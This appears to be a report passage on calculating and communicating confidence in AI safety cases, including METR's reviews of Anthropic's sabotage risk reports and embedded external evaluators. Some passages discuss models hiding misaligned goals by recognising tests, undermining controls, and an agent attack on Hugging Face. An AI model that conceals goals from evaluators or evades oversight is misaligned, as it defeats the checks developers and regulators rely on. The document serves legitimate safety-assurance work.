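The developer must next estimate how likely each residual doubt is to prove true and how much harm would result. For example, an aircraft designed to cope with two faults may one day have three. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, also want developers to add up their small doubts. If a program that checks code raises warnings it can't settle, and a person has to clear them by hand, ten warnings might be acceptable but 100 would not be.

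At this stage, Barrett and colleagues had difficulty with a doubt in their example about whether monitoring would detect a new kind of cyberattack within a day. To assess that risk, experts would have to estimate the harm from attacks that nobody has thought of yet, but the safety case included monitoring because nobody could foresee those attacks. Assurance 2.0 has no method for this, and the same problem will probably come up wherever a developer relies on monitoring to detect unforeseen problems.

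The developer calculates confidence only after these steps. The calculation wouldn't reveal a missing sub-claim, so a number for an unsound argument would be meaningless however carefully the assessors estimated its inputs.

### The product and the sum of doubts

Suppose a top-level claim depends on two parts, A and B, and both have to be true. The parts can be leaf claims or side-claims, since the calculation treats them alike. The probability that both are true is the probability of A times the probability of B given A. If A and B are independent, this simplifies to the product method:

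probabilistic confidence = P(A) × P(B)

With more parts, the assessor keeps multiplying.

The other formula works with doubt, which is 1 minus the probability that a part is true. The argument fails if either part is false:

P(A or B is false) = P(A is false) + P(B is false) − P(both are false)

Assessors often don't know the last term, but it can't be negative. Leaving it out can only make the total doubt too high. This gives a lower bound:

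probabilistic confidence ≥ 1 − (doubt about A + doubt about B)

The bound holds however the parts are related. If the doubts add up to more than 1, the assessor records a bound of 0.

Suppose the doubt is 0.1 for A and 0.2 for B. The chance that both are true then depends on how the doubts overlap.

| How the doubts overlap | Chance that both parts are true |
|---|---|
| A and B are never both false (mutually exclusive doubts) | 0.70 |
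| The doubts are independent | 0.72 |
| A is false only when B is false too | 0.80 |

The sum-of-doubts formula gives 0.70. It is exact only when the doubts are mutually exclusive, though Barrett and colleagues mistakenly write that it is exact when they are independent. Independent doubts sometimes overlap by chance, and the product method allows for that. The difference between the two results is small when the doubts are small, as it is here.

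### A seven-day shutdown

Barrett and colleagues applied both formulas to their example of a developer that claims it can detect a new type of cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. For each of the three activities involved, the assessors need the probability that the claim is true given its evidence, and the probability that a side-claim is true, such as that a test of the emergency procedure was realistic. The values are only illustrations.

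| Activity | Claim given its evidence | Side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the attack within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Update the safety case within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Take the model offline within one day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

A seventh value, 0.8, is for the side-claim that there is no delay between the three activities. The product method gives 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 × 0.8, or 0.17. The seven doubts add up to 1.5, so the sum-of-doubts bound is 0.

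A lower bound of 0 means that these seven values alone can't rule out that the argument is certainly wrong. The upper limit is 0.6, the chance that the weakest part is true, because the chance that all the parts are true can't be higher than the chance that any one of them is. Without knowing how the parts are related, an assessor could therefore defend any value from 0 to 0.6.

Bloomfield and Rushby returned to this example in their 2025 report and argued that the product is exact here. The developer promises to update its safety case within five days *of detecting the attack*, so 0.81 is the probability of an update given detection, and the calculation doesn't need to assume independence. They calculated 21.8% for the three activities. Multiplying by the side-claim that joins them, as their method requires, brings this back to 17%.

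Even then, 17% is the chance that every part of the argument holds, and the claim could still be true if one part failed. If detection took two days and the update took three, the developer would have missed one of its limits and still met the seven-day deadline. The calculation treats this as a failure, so it underestimates the chance that the claim is true.

Barrett and colleagues also worked backwards from a target of 95% confidence in the main claim. If the claim has seven parts with equal confidence, each part needs about 99.3% by either formula. They doubted that anyone could justify such figures for claims about the future.

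A whole safety case has many more parts. If it had 100, each would need a confidence of about 99.95%, a doubt of one in 2,000, for the product to reach 95%. If each part were really at 99.5%, the product would be only 61%. No expert can reliably tell 99.95% from 99.5% on a question like this. Even repeat runs of Barrett and colleagues' simulated panel differed by several percentage points.

### Why a more thorough case scores lower

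Under both formulas, adding a part with any doubt lowers the result, and leaving out an assumption has the same effect as treating it as certain. If the developer in the shutdown example had never written down its four side-claims, the product would have been 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 43% instead of 17%. The argument would have been worse, because it would still have depended on the same four assumptions and no reviewer could have questioned them.

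The effect grows quickly with the size of the case. Bloomfield and Rushby describe an argument in which every claim rests on three sub-claims and a side-claim, and every input at the bottom has a value of 0.99. With one level, multiplying the inputs gives the top-level claim a value of 0.96. With four levels, there are 256 inputs and the product is below 0.08. The product depends only on the values at the bottom, however the claims are arranged.

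Adding steps to an argument can also reduce doubt. The aircraft software standard DO-178C lets developers of less critical software argue directly from the code to the main requirements. Developers of more critical software must write detailed requirements that link the two, and check the code against them. If engineers would assign a confidence of 0.90 to one large step but 0.97 to each of two smaller steps, the product of the smaller steps is higher, at 0.94. The extra step helps only if the assessors are right that smaller steps deserve more trust.

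Bloomfield and Rushby also let assessors multiply a result by a factor they choose, or overwrite it, when a step has an unusually strong justification. Barrett and colleagues object that this is ad hoc and makes results hard to reproduce. They are right, because a developer that can adjust every step can reach almost any total.

### Parts that support a claim in different ways

Both formulas assume that a claim needs all its parts. In their 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby use different calculations depending on how the parts contribute to the claim. They apply each calculation to three parts with values of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8.

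| How the parts support the claim | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The claim needs all three, and nobody knows how they are related | 1 − (0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2) | At least 0.55 |
| The claim needs all three, and they are independent | 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 | 0.61 |
| The claim needs all three, and each makes the next more likely | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Each covers a separate share of the risk (50, 30 and 20%) | Weighted average | 0.87 |
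| Each supports the whole claim, but they address the same concerns | Highest value | 0.90 |
| Each supports the whole claim, and their doubts are independent | 1 − (0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2) | 0.997 |

The same three values give anything from 0.55 to 0.997, so the choice of calculation can matter more than the estimates. A developer should have to justify that choice as carefully as any other step.

The weighted average suits a machine that meets its hazards by chance, because it gives the probability that the machine will cope with whichever hazard turns up. It can badly mislead when an attacker chooses the hazard. Suppose a company has blocked three ways of getting a computer worm out of its AI assistant, and the three values are the chances that each block works. An attacker who can try all three needs only one block to fail, so the chance of keeping the worm in is 0.61 if the blocks are independent,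 rather than the average of 0.87.

Confidence in a claim increases most when it has alternative lines of support. Suppose testing gives 95% confidence that software contains no dangerous leftover code, and static analysis, which examines code without running it, gives 90%. If the doubts about the two methods are independent, the chance that both are misleading is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, so the combined confidence is 99.5%.

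Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply by the assessors' confidence that the two methods are independent. If that confidence is 90%, the result falls from 99.5% to just under 90%. This is a flaw, because testing alone had given 95%, and static analysis can't make the software worse. If the methods overlap completely, confidence is still 95%. Weighting the two possibilities gives 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

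In the shutdown example, adding a second monitoring system as good as the existing one would raise the value for detection from 0.48 to 0.73 and the overall product from 17% to 26%, if the doubts about the two systems were independent. Even perfect detection would raise the product only to 36%, because the other activities would still be weak.

If nine overlapping tests each gave only 50% confidence in a claim, assessors who wrongly treated the tests as independent would calculate a combined confidence of 99.8%. This calculation would have been badly wrong for DeepMind's nine versions of one situational awareness problem.

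### Bayesian networks and Dempster-Shafer theory

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from each item to the items it influences, with a table of probabilities for each item. It can include connections between parts, which the simple formulas leave out. For example, Barrett and colleagues point out that monitoring, updating and shutdown may share a budget and a team. Suppose assessors have made a separate estimate for each activity, and the team has a 70% chance of having enough staff when an attack comes.

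| Activity | Chance of success with enough staff | Chance of success with too few | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| Update | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| Shutdown | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

The overall values are the same as before, but the chance that all three activities succeed is now 0.29, compared with 0.22 if they were independent. With the joining side-claim, the result rises from 0.17 to 0.23 because the failures tend to happen together, when the team is short of staff.

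This small network needs seven estimates, compared with three for the product, and an item with ten yes-or-no influences would need 1,024 unless the assessors simplified it. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) describes one method that requires a degree of belief for every leaf, a number for every link and, for every higher claim, a "leakage" value and a choice of "and" or "or".

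A safety case doesn't record which parts influence each other, so someone has to draw the network by hand. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend doing this only for steps with complicated dependencies. They tried it on an argument about software testing, using probabilities they admit were "plucked from the air". The exercise still pointed to a weakness in the argument, which relied on an unsupported assumption that the method for judging test results was correct.

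Dempster-Shafer theory lets an assessor leave some belief uncommitted. After reading the evidence for the shutdown procedure, she might assign 0.6 to the claim that it works and 0.1 to the claim that it fails, leaving 0.3 uncommitted. Her belief that it works is then 0.6, and the plausibility of that claim, which is 1 minus the belief against it, is 0.9. A single probability of 0.6 would count the remaining 0.4 against the claim, although 0.3 of that reflects missing evidence.

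The difficulty comes in combining assessments. Suppose two independent sources each assign 0.6 to belief in the claim, 0.1 to disbelief and leave 0.3 uncommitted. Then 0.12 of their combined belief is contradictory, with one source for the claim and the other against it. Dempster's original rule discards that portion and rescales the rest, which raises belief in the claim to 0.82. Ronald Yager's variant adds the contradictory portion to the uncommitted belief instead, which gives 0.72. Researchers have proposed many other rules, which Bloomfield and Rushby take as a sign that the matter is unsettled. They also think the theory is better suited to weighing evidence than to the logical steps that build on it.

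It also needs many inputs. Diemert and colleagues describe a recent version in which an analyst gives two numbers for each leaf, each link between claims, and each higher claim.

### What tests and engineers' experience show

In 2017 Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway published a study of 12 methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments, most of which used Bayesian networks or Dempster-Shafer theory. According to Diemert and colleagues, the pair had little success reproducing the published examples, and some of their results were implausible. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the methods needed more validation before anyone used them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service.

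In one of Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples, a system was supposed to be safe because engineers had eliminated every hazard on a list. The published calculation gave 85% confidence that the list was complete and 89.5% confidence that the system was safe. When they lowered the first figure to 0.01%, meaning the list was almost certainly incomplete, confidence in the system's safety fell only to 86.4%.

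Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Assurance 2.0 would have rejected the altered argument before any calculation, because nobody could accept a side-claim with a value of 0.01%. Their method would also have responded properly to less extreme changes, giving 76.5% when confidence in the list is 85% and 89.9% when that confidence is 99.9%.

Bloomfield and Rushby have a weaker answer to another counterexample. If an argument has two sub-claims at 95% and 50%, a simple average gives 72.5%. If someone splits the stronger sub-claim into ten, all still at 95%, the average rises to 90.9% although nothing about the system has changed. They call this contrived and expect assessors to give the smaller pieces lower values. Their method already allows a better safeguard, which is to have the ten pieces share the weight of the original so that the average stays at 72.5%. This doesn't work if assessors give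 every sub-claim an equal weight.

These replies show that the new method avoids some known errors, but not that its results are accurate. To test accuracy, researchers would need to apply the method to many systems and later check whether the ones with higher values had fewer accidents. Barrett and colleagues note Graydon and Holloway's finding that supporters of numerical methods usually illustrate them with examples instead of testing them in experiments or against historical records. Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 report also relies on examples.

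Engineers who work on safety cases are mostly sceptical of numerical methods. Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people with experience of real cases. By Barrett and colleagues' count, 13 viewed these methods negatively, one viewed them positively, and five had no opinion or were unclear. Some doubted that anyone could reduce the evidence for a claim to one number, or that the results would be trustworthy. The one supporter had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could give useful estimates for them.

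The interviewees came from the researchers' own professional networks. The most common ways they gained confidence were peer review, looking for defeaters, and checklists, while at most two of them named Assurance 2.0, Bayesian networks or Dempster-Shafer theory. Their scepticism therefore probably comes more from general doubts than from bad experiences with these methods, but it suggests that a developer would struggle to find reviewers who trusted a calculated confidence level.

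Bloomfield and Rushby designed the calculation for comparisons, such as finding the weak parts of an argument or deciding where cheaper evidence is enough for a less critical system, and they don't want anyone to rely on the absolute value either. In the shutdown example, raising the evidence value for detection from 0.6 to 0.8 would lift the product from 17% to 23%, while making the evidence for updates perfect would lift it only to 19%. A developer that could make only one improvement should therefore work on detection, even if 17% were far too low.

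Using the calculated confidence for comparisons within one argument seems reasonable, as long as the developer checks that modest changes in the estimates don't change the ranking. Comparing two developers' cases is much riskier, because the developer that wrote down more of its assumptions would tend to get the lower number. A regulator also shouldn't set a minimum value, because that would reward developers for leaving assumptions out.

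### A probability of harm inside the claim

A developer can also include a probability in the top-level claim itself, for example that the chance of a certain harm is below 1%. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer this when the aim is a strong case for a particular level of risk. The evidence and the steps of the argument must then support that figure directly.

In the earlier example, testers tried 300 times to get a working worm out of the AI assistant and failed every time. Suppose a reviewer initially thought every success rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely. After the 300 failures, her probabilistic confidence that the rate is below 1% would be 95%. The 1% is part of the claim, and the 95% is her confidence in that claim, only for attempts like those in the test.

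Even a true claim of this kind may not be good enough, because at a success rate of just under 1%, a thousand amateurs making one attempt each would produce nearly ten worms. Testing alone can't support much smaller probabilities. Bloomfield and Rushby explain in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024) that if all we know about a system is that it has run for some number of hours without failing, the chance that it will run that long again without failing is only about 50%. To show by testing that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would have to run it for around 115,000 years.

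Aircraft engineers get round this by combining tests with an argument that the system has no dangerous faults. If it has none, it won't fail dangerously at all, so:

chance of failure = (1 − probabilistic confidence that there are no faults) × chance of failure if there are faults

If assessors are 90% confident that a system has no faults, and any faults would give it a one-in-100 chance of failing on each use, the overall chance of failure on each use is one in 1,000. Their 90% confidence also means that the chance that the system never fails dangerously is at least 90%, however many flights that type of aircraft makes.

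More cautious versions of this calculation combine the 90% with a record of use without failures. These versions still need the 90% first, and Bloomfield and Rushby concede that it may be hard to reach with their generic formulas. They expect people to make the final judgement about whether a case is good enough.

The approach may transfer poorly to AI misuse. Past flights are a fair guide to future flights, but attackers learn from their failures and try something else. It is also hard to say what it would mean for a language model to have no faults.

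When the claim contains a very small probability, doubts about the argument can matter far more than the probability itself. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for the overall risk:

overall risk = P(argument is right) × risk if it is right + P(argument is wrong) × risk if it is wrong

Suppose a developer argues that its model has a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the threshold in Buhl and colleagues' sketch. A regulator is 95% sure that the argument is right, and thinks the chance would be one in 1,000 if it is wrong. The overall risk is then about one in 20,000, which is 500 times the developer's figure. Almost all of this risk comes from the 5% chance that the argument is wrong. Lowering the developer's figure to one in a billion would make almost no difference, but raising the regulator's confidence from 95% to 99% would reduce the overall risk by about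 four-fifths.

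## Reporting confidence to those who decide whether to release a model

A complete safety case can contain hundreds of claims, and the executive or regulator who has to act on it may lack the technical background to check them. Barrett and colleagues proposed showing this person a diagram with four separate readings and a short accompanying text. AI companies have since begun to publish assessments of their own models' risks, and outside reviewers have rated some of them in a similar way.

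### Four readings side by side

The diagram has separate readings for the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement and the quantified confidence in the top-level claim. Unlike a single IPCC confidence level, these readings show where a case is weak. An executive who sees good evidence and a poor argument knows that the engineers need to fix their reasoning before they run more tests.

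Agreement on a safety case depends on who has reviewed it, whereas at the IPCC it depends on how far a research field concurs. Barrett and colleagues want reviewers with different incentives so that the decision-maker can trust that no single party's bias has shaped the case. Regulators or their delegates would also take part in developing a cyber safety case.

Suppose a developer, an insurer and a regulator all accept a safety case. The developer profits from the release, while the insurer pays and the regulator takes the blame if something goes wrong. Their agreement is stronger evidence for the case than agreement among three of the developer's employees, because no single motive would lead all three parties to the same mistake. But a flaw in test data they all relied on could still mislead them.

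The definition also covers who must examine the case but not what the rating should be if they disagree. And a regulator who helped develop the case would be reviewing some of its own work. "Independent review" would be a clearer label than "scientific agreement", with any dissent printed next to it.

### What to make of a low number

In the sample diagram, quantified confidence is low. Barrett and colleagues think a realistic cyber safety case might well get such a result today, and that the decision-maker would rightly ask questions about it. The other three readings should be good for any case that has passed all the checks in Assurance 2.0.

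An executive could easily misread this combination. The low number estimates the chance that every part of the argument holds, and it falls as engineers write down more of their assumptions. It doesn't mean that the model is probably dangerous. But she also shouldn't count the readings as three votes to one for release, because one weak assumption can be enough to make the argument fail.

She would do better to ask which doubts are holding the number down. Barrett and colleagues considered two doubts in their seven-day shutdown example. A new kind of attack might go undetected for weeks, or managers under pressure to keep the model online might not follow the shutdown procedure. Refuting the first doubt would raise the calculated confidence from 0.17 to 0.25, and refuting the second would raise it to 0.20. To decide which to investigate first, they used this score, here with equal weights:

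priority = (probability that the doubt is right + gain in confidence from refuting it) / effort

With the illustrative values, the first doubt scores (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6 = 1.38 and the second scores (0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8 = 0.85. The gains are so small compared with the probabilities that swapping them would not change the ranking. The executive should also notice the 0.75, because it means an investigation would probably confirm the first doubt. The developer would then have to change the model or the argument instead of gaining confidence.

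Barrett and colleagues expect that calculated confidence in a completed cyber case could easily be very low, even zero. If most cases get a low number, it won't help an executive tell good cases from bad ones, and she will learn to ignore it. The number should probably stay off the diagram until someone shows that executives can use it to tell cases apart. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a more realistic aim may be for developers and regulators to reach a detailed shared understanding of the risks and of how rigorously the developer has tried to reduce them.

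### The text next to the diagram

The text should first define the words in the top-level claim, such as "unacceptable risk". The developer should also explain what "the system" includes, which DeepMind's reviewers struggled to establish. Plain language is especially important for governments. At a UK workshop, regulators from several industries said they had too few technical experts and found it hard to recruit more.

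Barrett and colleagues also suggest adding a "sentencing statement", an idea from Bloomfield and Rushby. In it, the case's evaluator gives a verdict in the first person, such as "I judge the proposed system satisfies the claim". The evaluator then explains why the judgement is sound, whether the evidence is sufficient, which doubts they explored, how they dealt with biases, and what evidence could have disproved the claim.

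The last item is probably the most useful, because an evaluator who can't name any result that would have changed their mind has not really tested the claim. The statement also makes one person answerable for the judgement. However, an evaluator in a hurry could fill in the template without doing the work behind it.

Barrett and colleagues advise stating risks negatively, as the chance of harm. Patients are more willing to take a drug when told it has a 90% chance of causing no side effects than when told it has a 10% chance of causing some. But confidence ratings are framed positively, so "95% confidence in the safety argument" sounds better than "a 5% chance that the safety argument is wrong". Printing both would avoid pushing the reader in either direction.

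They call for formal tests of such diagrams, including randomised trials with different groups of users, and want the designers kept out of the feedback rounds, but they report no test of their own diagram. Friedman and Zeckhauser's experiment with officials comes closest, but it used plain sentences about intelligence estimates. Researchers could run a simple, direct test by giving two hundred managers the same flawed safety case, half with four readings and half with a single level, and comparing how often each group spotted the weak part.

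### METR's ratings of Anthropic's risk reports

In 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, meaning autonomous misaligned actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed the report in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The review rates each major claim separately on whether Anthropic explained its evidence clearly, whether the analysis supports the claim, and whether METR agrees with the claim.

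These ratings resemble the first three readings that Barrett and colleagues proposed, but "agreement" has a third meaning here. It means one reviewer's belief in the claim, based on evidence from the report or elsewhere.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) uses the same method for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows the ratings for the main conclusion and the four general claims that support it. A "significant issue" creates real uncertainty about a claim but doesn't change the report's main conclusion.

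| Anthropic's claim | Analysis | Information | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk of a catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions is very low but not negligible | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| Models trained the current way are relatively unlikely to have dangerous misaligned goals | Significant issues | Sufficient | Mostly agree |
| Anthropic's tests found no evidence of such goals | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
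| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests | Significant issues | Sufficient | Uncertain |
| The model's limits make ambitious harmful actions very difficult under existing safeguards | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |

The "uncertain" entry in the table matters because, if the model could hide dangerous goals, Anthropic's tests would find nothing whether or not it had them, and the clean result would have a likelihood ratio close to 1. METR worried that the model might recognise when it was being tested and behave better. It also noted that Anthropic's tests had missed some minor misbehaviour, and that the main evidence for limits on the model's autonomous abilities was a small survey of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic had not specified how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would count as a sign of dangerous goals.

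METR agreed with the main conclusion anyway, partly because the public had been using the model for weeks without a major incident. It wrote that it would otherwise have been less confident, but did not say by how much. That record is good evidence for a reviewer, but it did not exist when the release was approved. The confidence that matters for a release decision is therefore the lower level METR would have had without it.

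In May 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence in Anthropic's report "inadequate to establish this". The report relied on a survey of how employees used the model, which METR criticised for its small sample and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had had only this report, but later evidence, including METR's own tests, persuaded it.

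This case would have scored poorly for evidence on Barrett and colleagues' diagram, even though its reviewer agreed with the conclusion. A single level that merged the two ratings would have hidden the poor score for evidence.

### Words without numbers

Anthropic states its risk levels in words, and small differences between them matter. In August 2026 it raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the 186-page document. A reader of METR's 2025 review might have taken the two terms as synonyms, because METR agreed in the executive summary that the risk of sabotage was "low" and later that it was "very low".

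Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) presents its argument as numbered claims, using likelihood terms such as "somewhat unlikely", which is on neither the IPCC's scale nor the US intelligence scale. One claim, supported by four sub-claims, is that it is "very unlikely" that severe misalignment exists across many situations without Anthropic having noticed.

| Basis for the sub-claim | Anthropic's term for such misalignment |
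|---|---|
| Experience with earlier models | Unlikely |
| Experience with training processes designed to produce misbehaviour | Somewhat unlikely |
| The training processes used for these models | Somewhat unlikely |
| Tests of these models' alignment | Unlikely |

Whether "very unlikely" follows depends on how independent the four bases are. Suppose a reader starts at 50%, and each basis alone would lower her estimate to 20% for "unlikely" or 35% for "somewhat unlikely". Together, the four would lower it to about 2% if they are independent, but only to 20% if they overlap completely. They probably overlap a good deal, since both past experience and present tests are reassuring only if Anthropic would have noticed a model that was hiding something.

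Elsewhere Anthropic has illustrated "very unlikely" with a case where models can't reliably carry out complex technical tasks and people closely review all their work. This shows when the term would apply, but two readers could still take it to mean very different probabilities. The IPCC's experience suggests that they would, and that printing a probability range next to each term would help.

### Who could check

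An outside reviewer's agreement means little if the company decides what the reviewer sees. Until recently, outsiders mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It wanted outside evaluators to have the same access as employees.

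Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like access" in October 2026, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment and workspace. A month later, OpenAI named four outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of these arrangements.

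| Assessor | Company | Arrangement | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | Risks from Anthropic's models |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them or their successors |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks on site | How well OpenAI's tests capture deception and similar behaviour |
| METR | OpenAI | Two planned assessments | Misbehaviour in one large training run, and OpenAI's monitoring |
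| Goodfire | OpenAI | Embedded researchers | The internal workings of models during training |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the access fell short of the promise.

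Under the Apollo Research terms he quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

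METR's terms for reviewing Anthropic's work have also changed. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), though it removed nothing. The three METR reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". METR saw far more for its next assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but to avoid helping competitors, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions.

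METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. This partial traceable account shows readers how much they are taking on trust, but they can't check whether METR weighed the undisclosed evidence well. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another reviewer might have reached a different conclusion.

An evaluator can have access without being independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and METR's people are too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

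METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence, sometimes severely, which counts against the idea that it simply approves what it is given. But it agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk in its reviews of October 2025 and of March, May and November 2026. That could be because Anthropic was right each time. How strongly METR's agreement supports Anthropic's conclusions depends on how often METR would have agreed if Anthropic had been wrong, and four reviews of one company can't establish that. A second reviewer with different ties would help. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from its management, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not done so.

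METR's agreements for an industry-wide assessment earlier in 2026 gave the participating companies no right to approve the publication. Even so, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* warns that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

### Whether the decision-maker understands the case

Even a well-reviewed safety case is of little use to an executive who doesn't understand it. In August 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues argued that the existence of a safety case no longer proves that anyone understands it. Companies are under pressure to release models quickly, and they increasingly use AI to write documents that read well but that perhaps nobody has thought through.

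They propose two additions. The first, an "Understanding Basis", explains why the case is good enough to rely on. It must show that the argument is coherent and based on facts, and that its simplifications are true enough for the decision. It must also compare the argument with outside sources and explain any disagreement. This last requirement is closer to what the IPCC means by agreement than the 2025 definition was.

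The second is a "Personal Understanding Statement", in which the decision-maker claims to understand the case well enough to decide. The claim covers the decision itself, how it is framed, the system in its setting, and the justification for the system's safety. For each, the decision-maker must show that they can explain it, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. They also list what they don't understand and say whether it matters.

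For example, an executive deciding whether to release the AI assistant that might write computer worms could be asked what she would expect if testers had a week for each attempt instead of an hour. She would struggle to answer if she had read only the conclusion. A sentencing statement contains a similar claim to understand the system but does not test that claim.

The team tried the method on the imaginary robot maker that wanted to use Gemini 2.5, and on the argument in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They wrote tests for every combination of subject and ability, but did not give them to any decision-makers, so nobody knows whether executives would agree to take the tests, whether a good score reflects real understanding, or whether people who pass make better decisions. Some of the people who ran the trial had also designed the method.

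Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues expect that for the most critical decisions, understanding will be spread across many people and documents. One executive's statement could then cover only part of that understanding, and she would have to show she had good reason to trust the specialists for the rest.

### Risk reports or safety cases

Ryan Greenblatt objected that safety cases distort people's thinking by requiring them to argue for safety. Developers can instead publish risk reports that estimate how dangerous their models are, whatever the answer.

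Reporting a level of risk lets readers see when it changes. When Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", readers could see that the situation had worsened. A safety case arguing that the risk was acceptable would have reached the same conclusion both times. A risk report is also easier to publish while people still disagree about it. In 2025 Anthropic chose not to wait for consensus and released its pilot report with two critical reviews, one by METR and one by an internal team.

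A structured argument is useful because it shows which claims depend on which evidence. In its 2025 review, METR complained that Anthropic had not made clear which evidence would change the conclusion if it proved wrong. In a safety case, a reviewer can remove a piece of evidence and see which claims lose their support.

A safety case also has to end by claiming that the risk is acceptable, so someone has to decide what "acceptable" means. A risk rating alone can leave that undecided. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in mid-July were low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. An executive who read only the "low" rating would have missed the threshold finding, which was the one most likely to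 require action.

In practice the two formats overlap. Anthropic's August report has numbered claims and sub-claims, much like a safety case, and METR could rate the earlier sabotage reports claim by claim because Anthropic had written them that way. A better document would combine the two formats. Its writers would set thresholds before they start, then make a structured argument, and they would be free to conclude that the risk is too high. Neither format removes the pressure on a company to reach a convenient answer, because staff who want a release can write "low risk" as easily as "safe". Outside reviewers therefore need to see the evidence, and to be able to publish their disagreement before the release rather than weeks after it.
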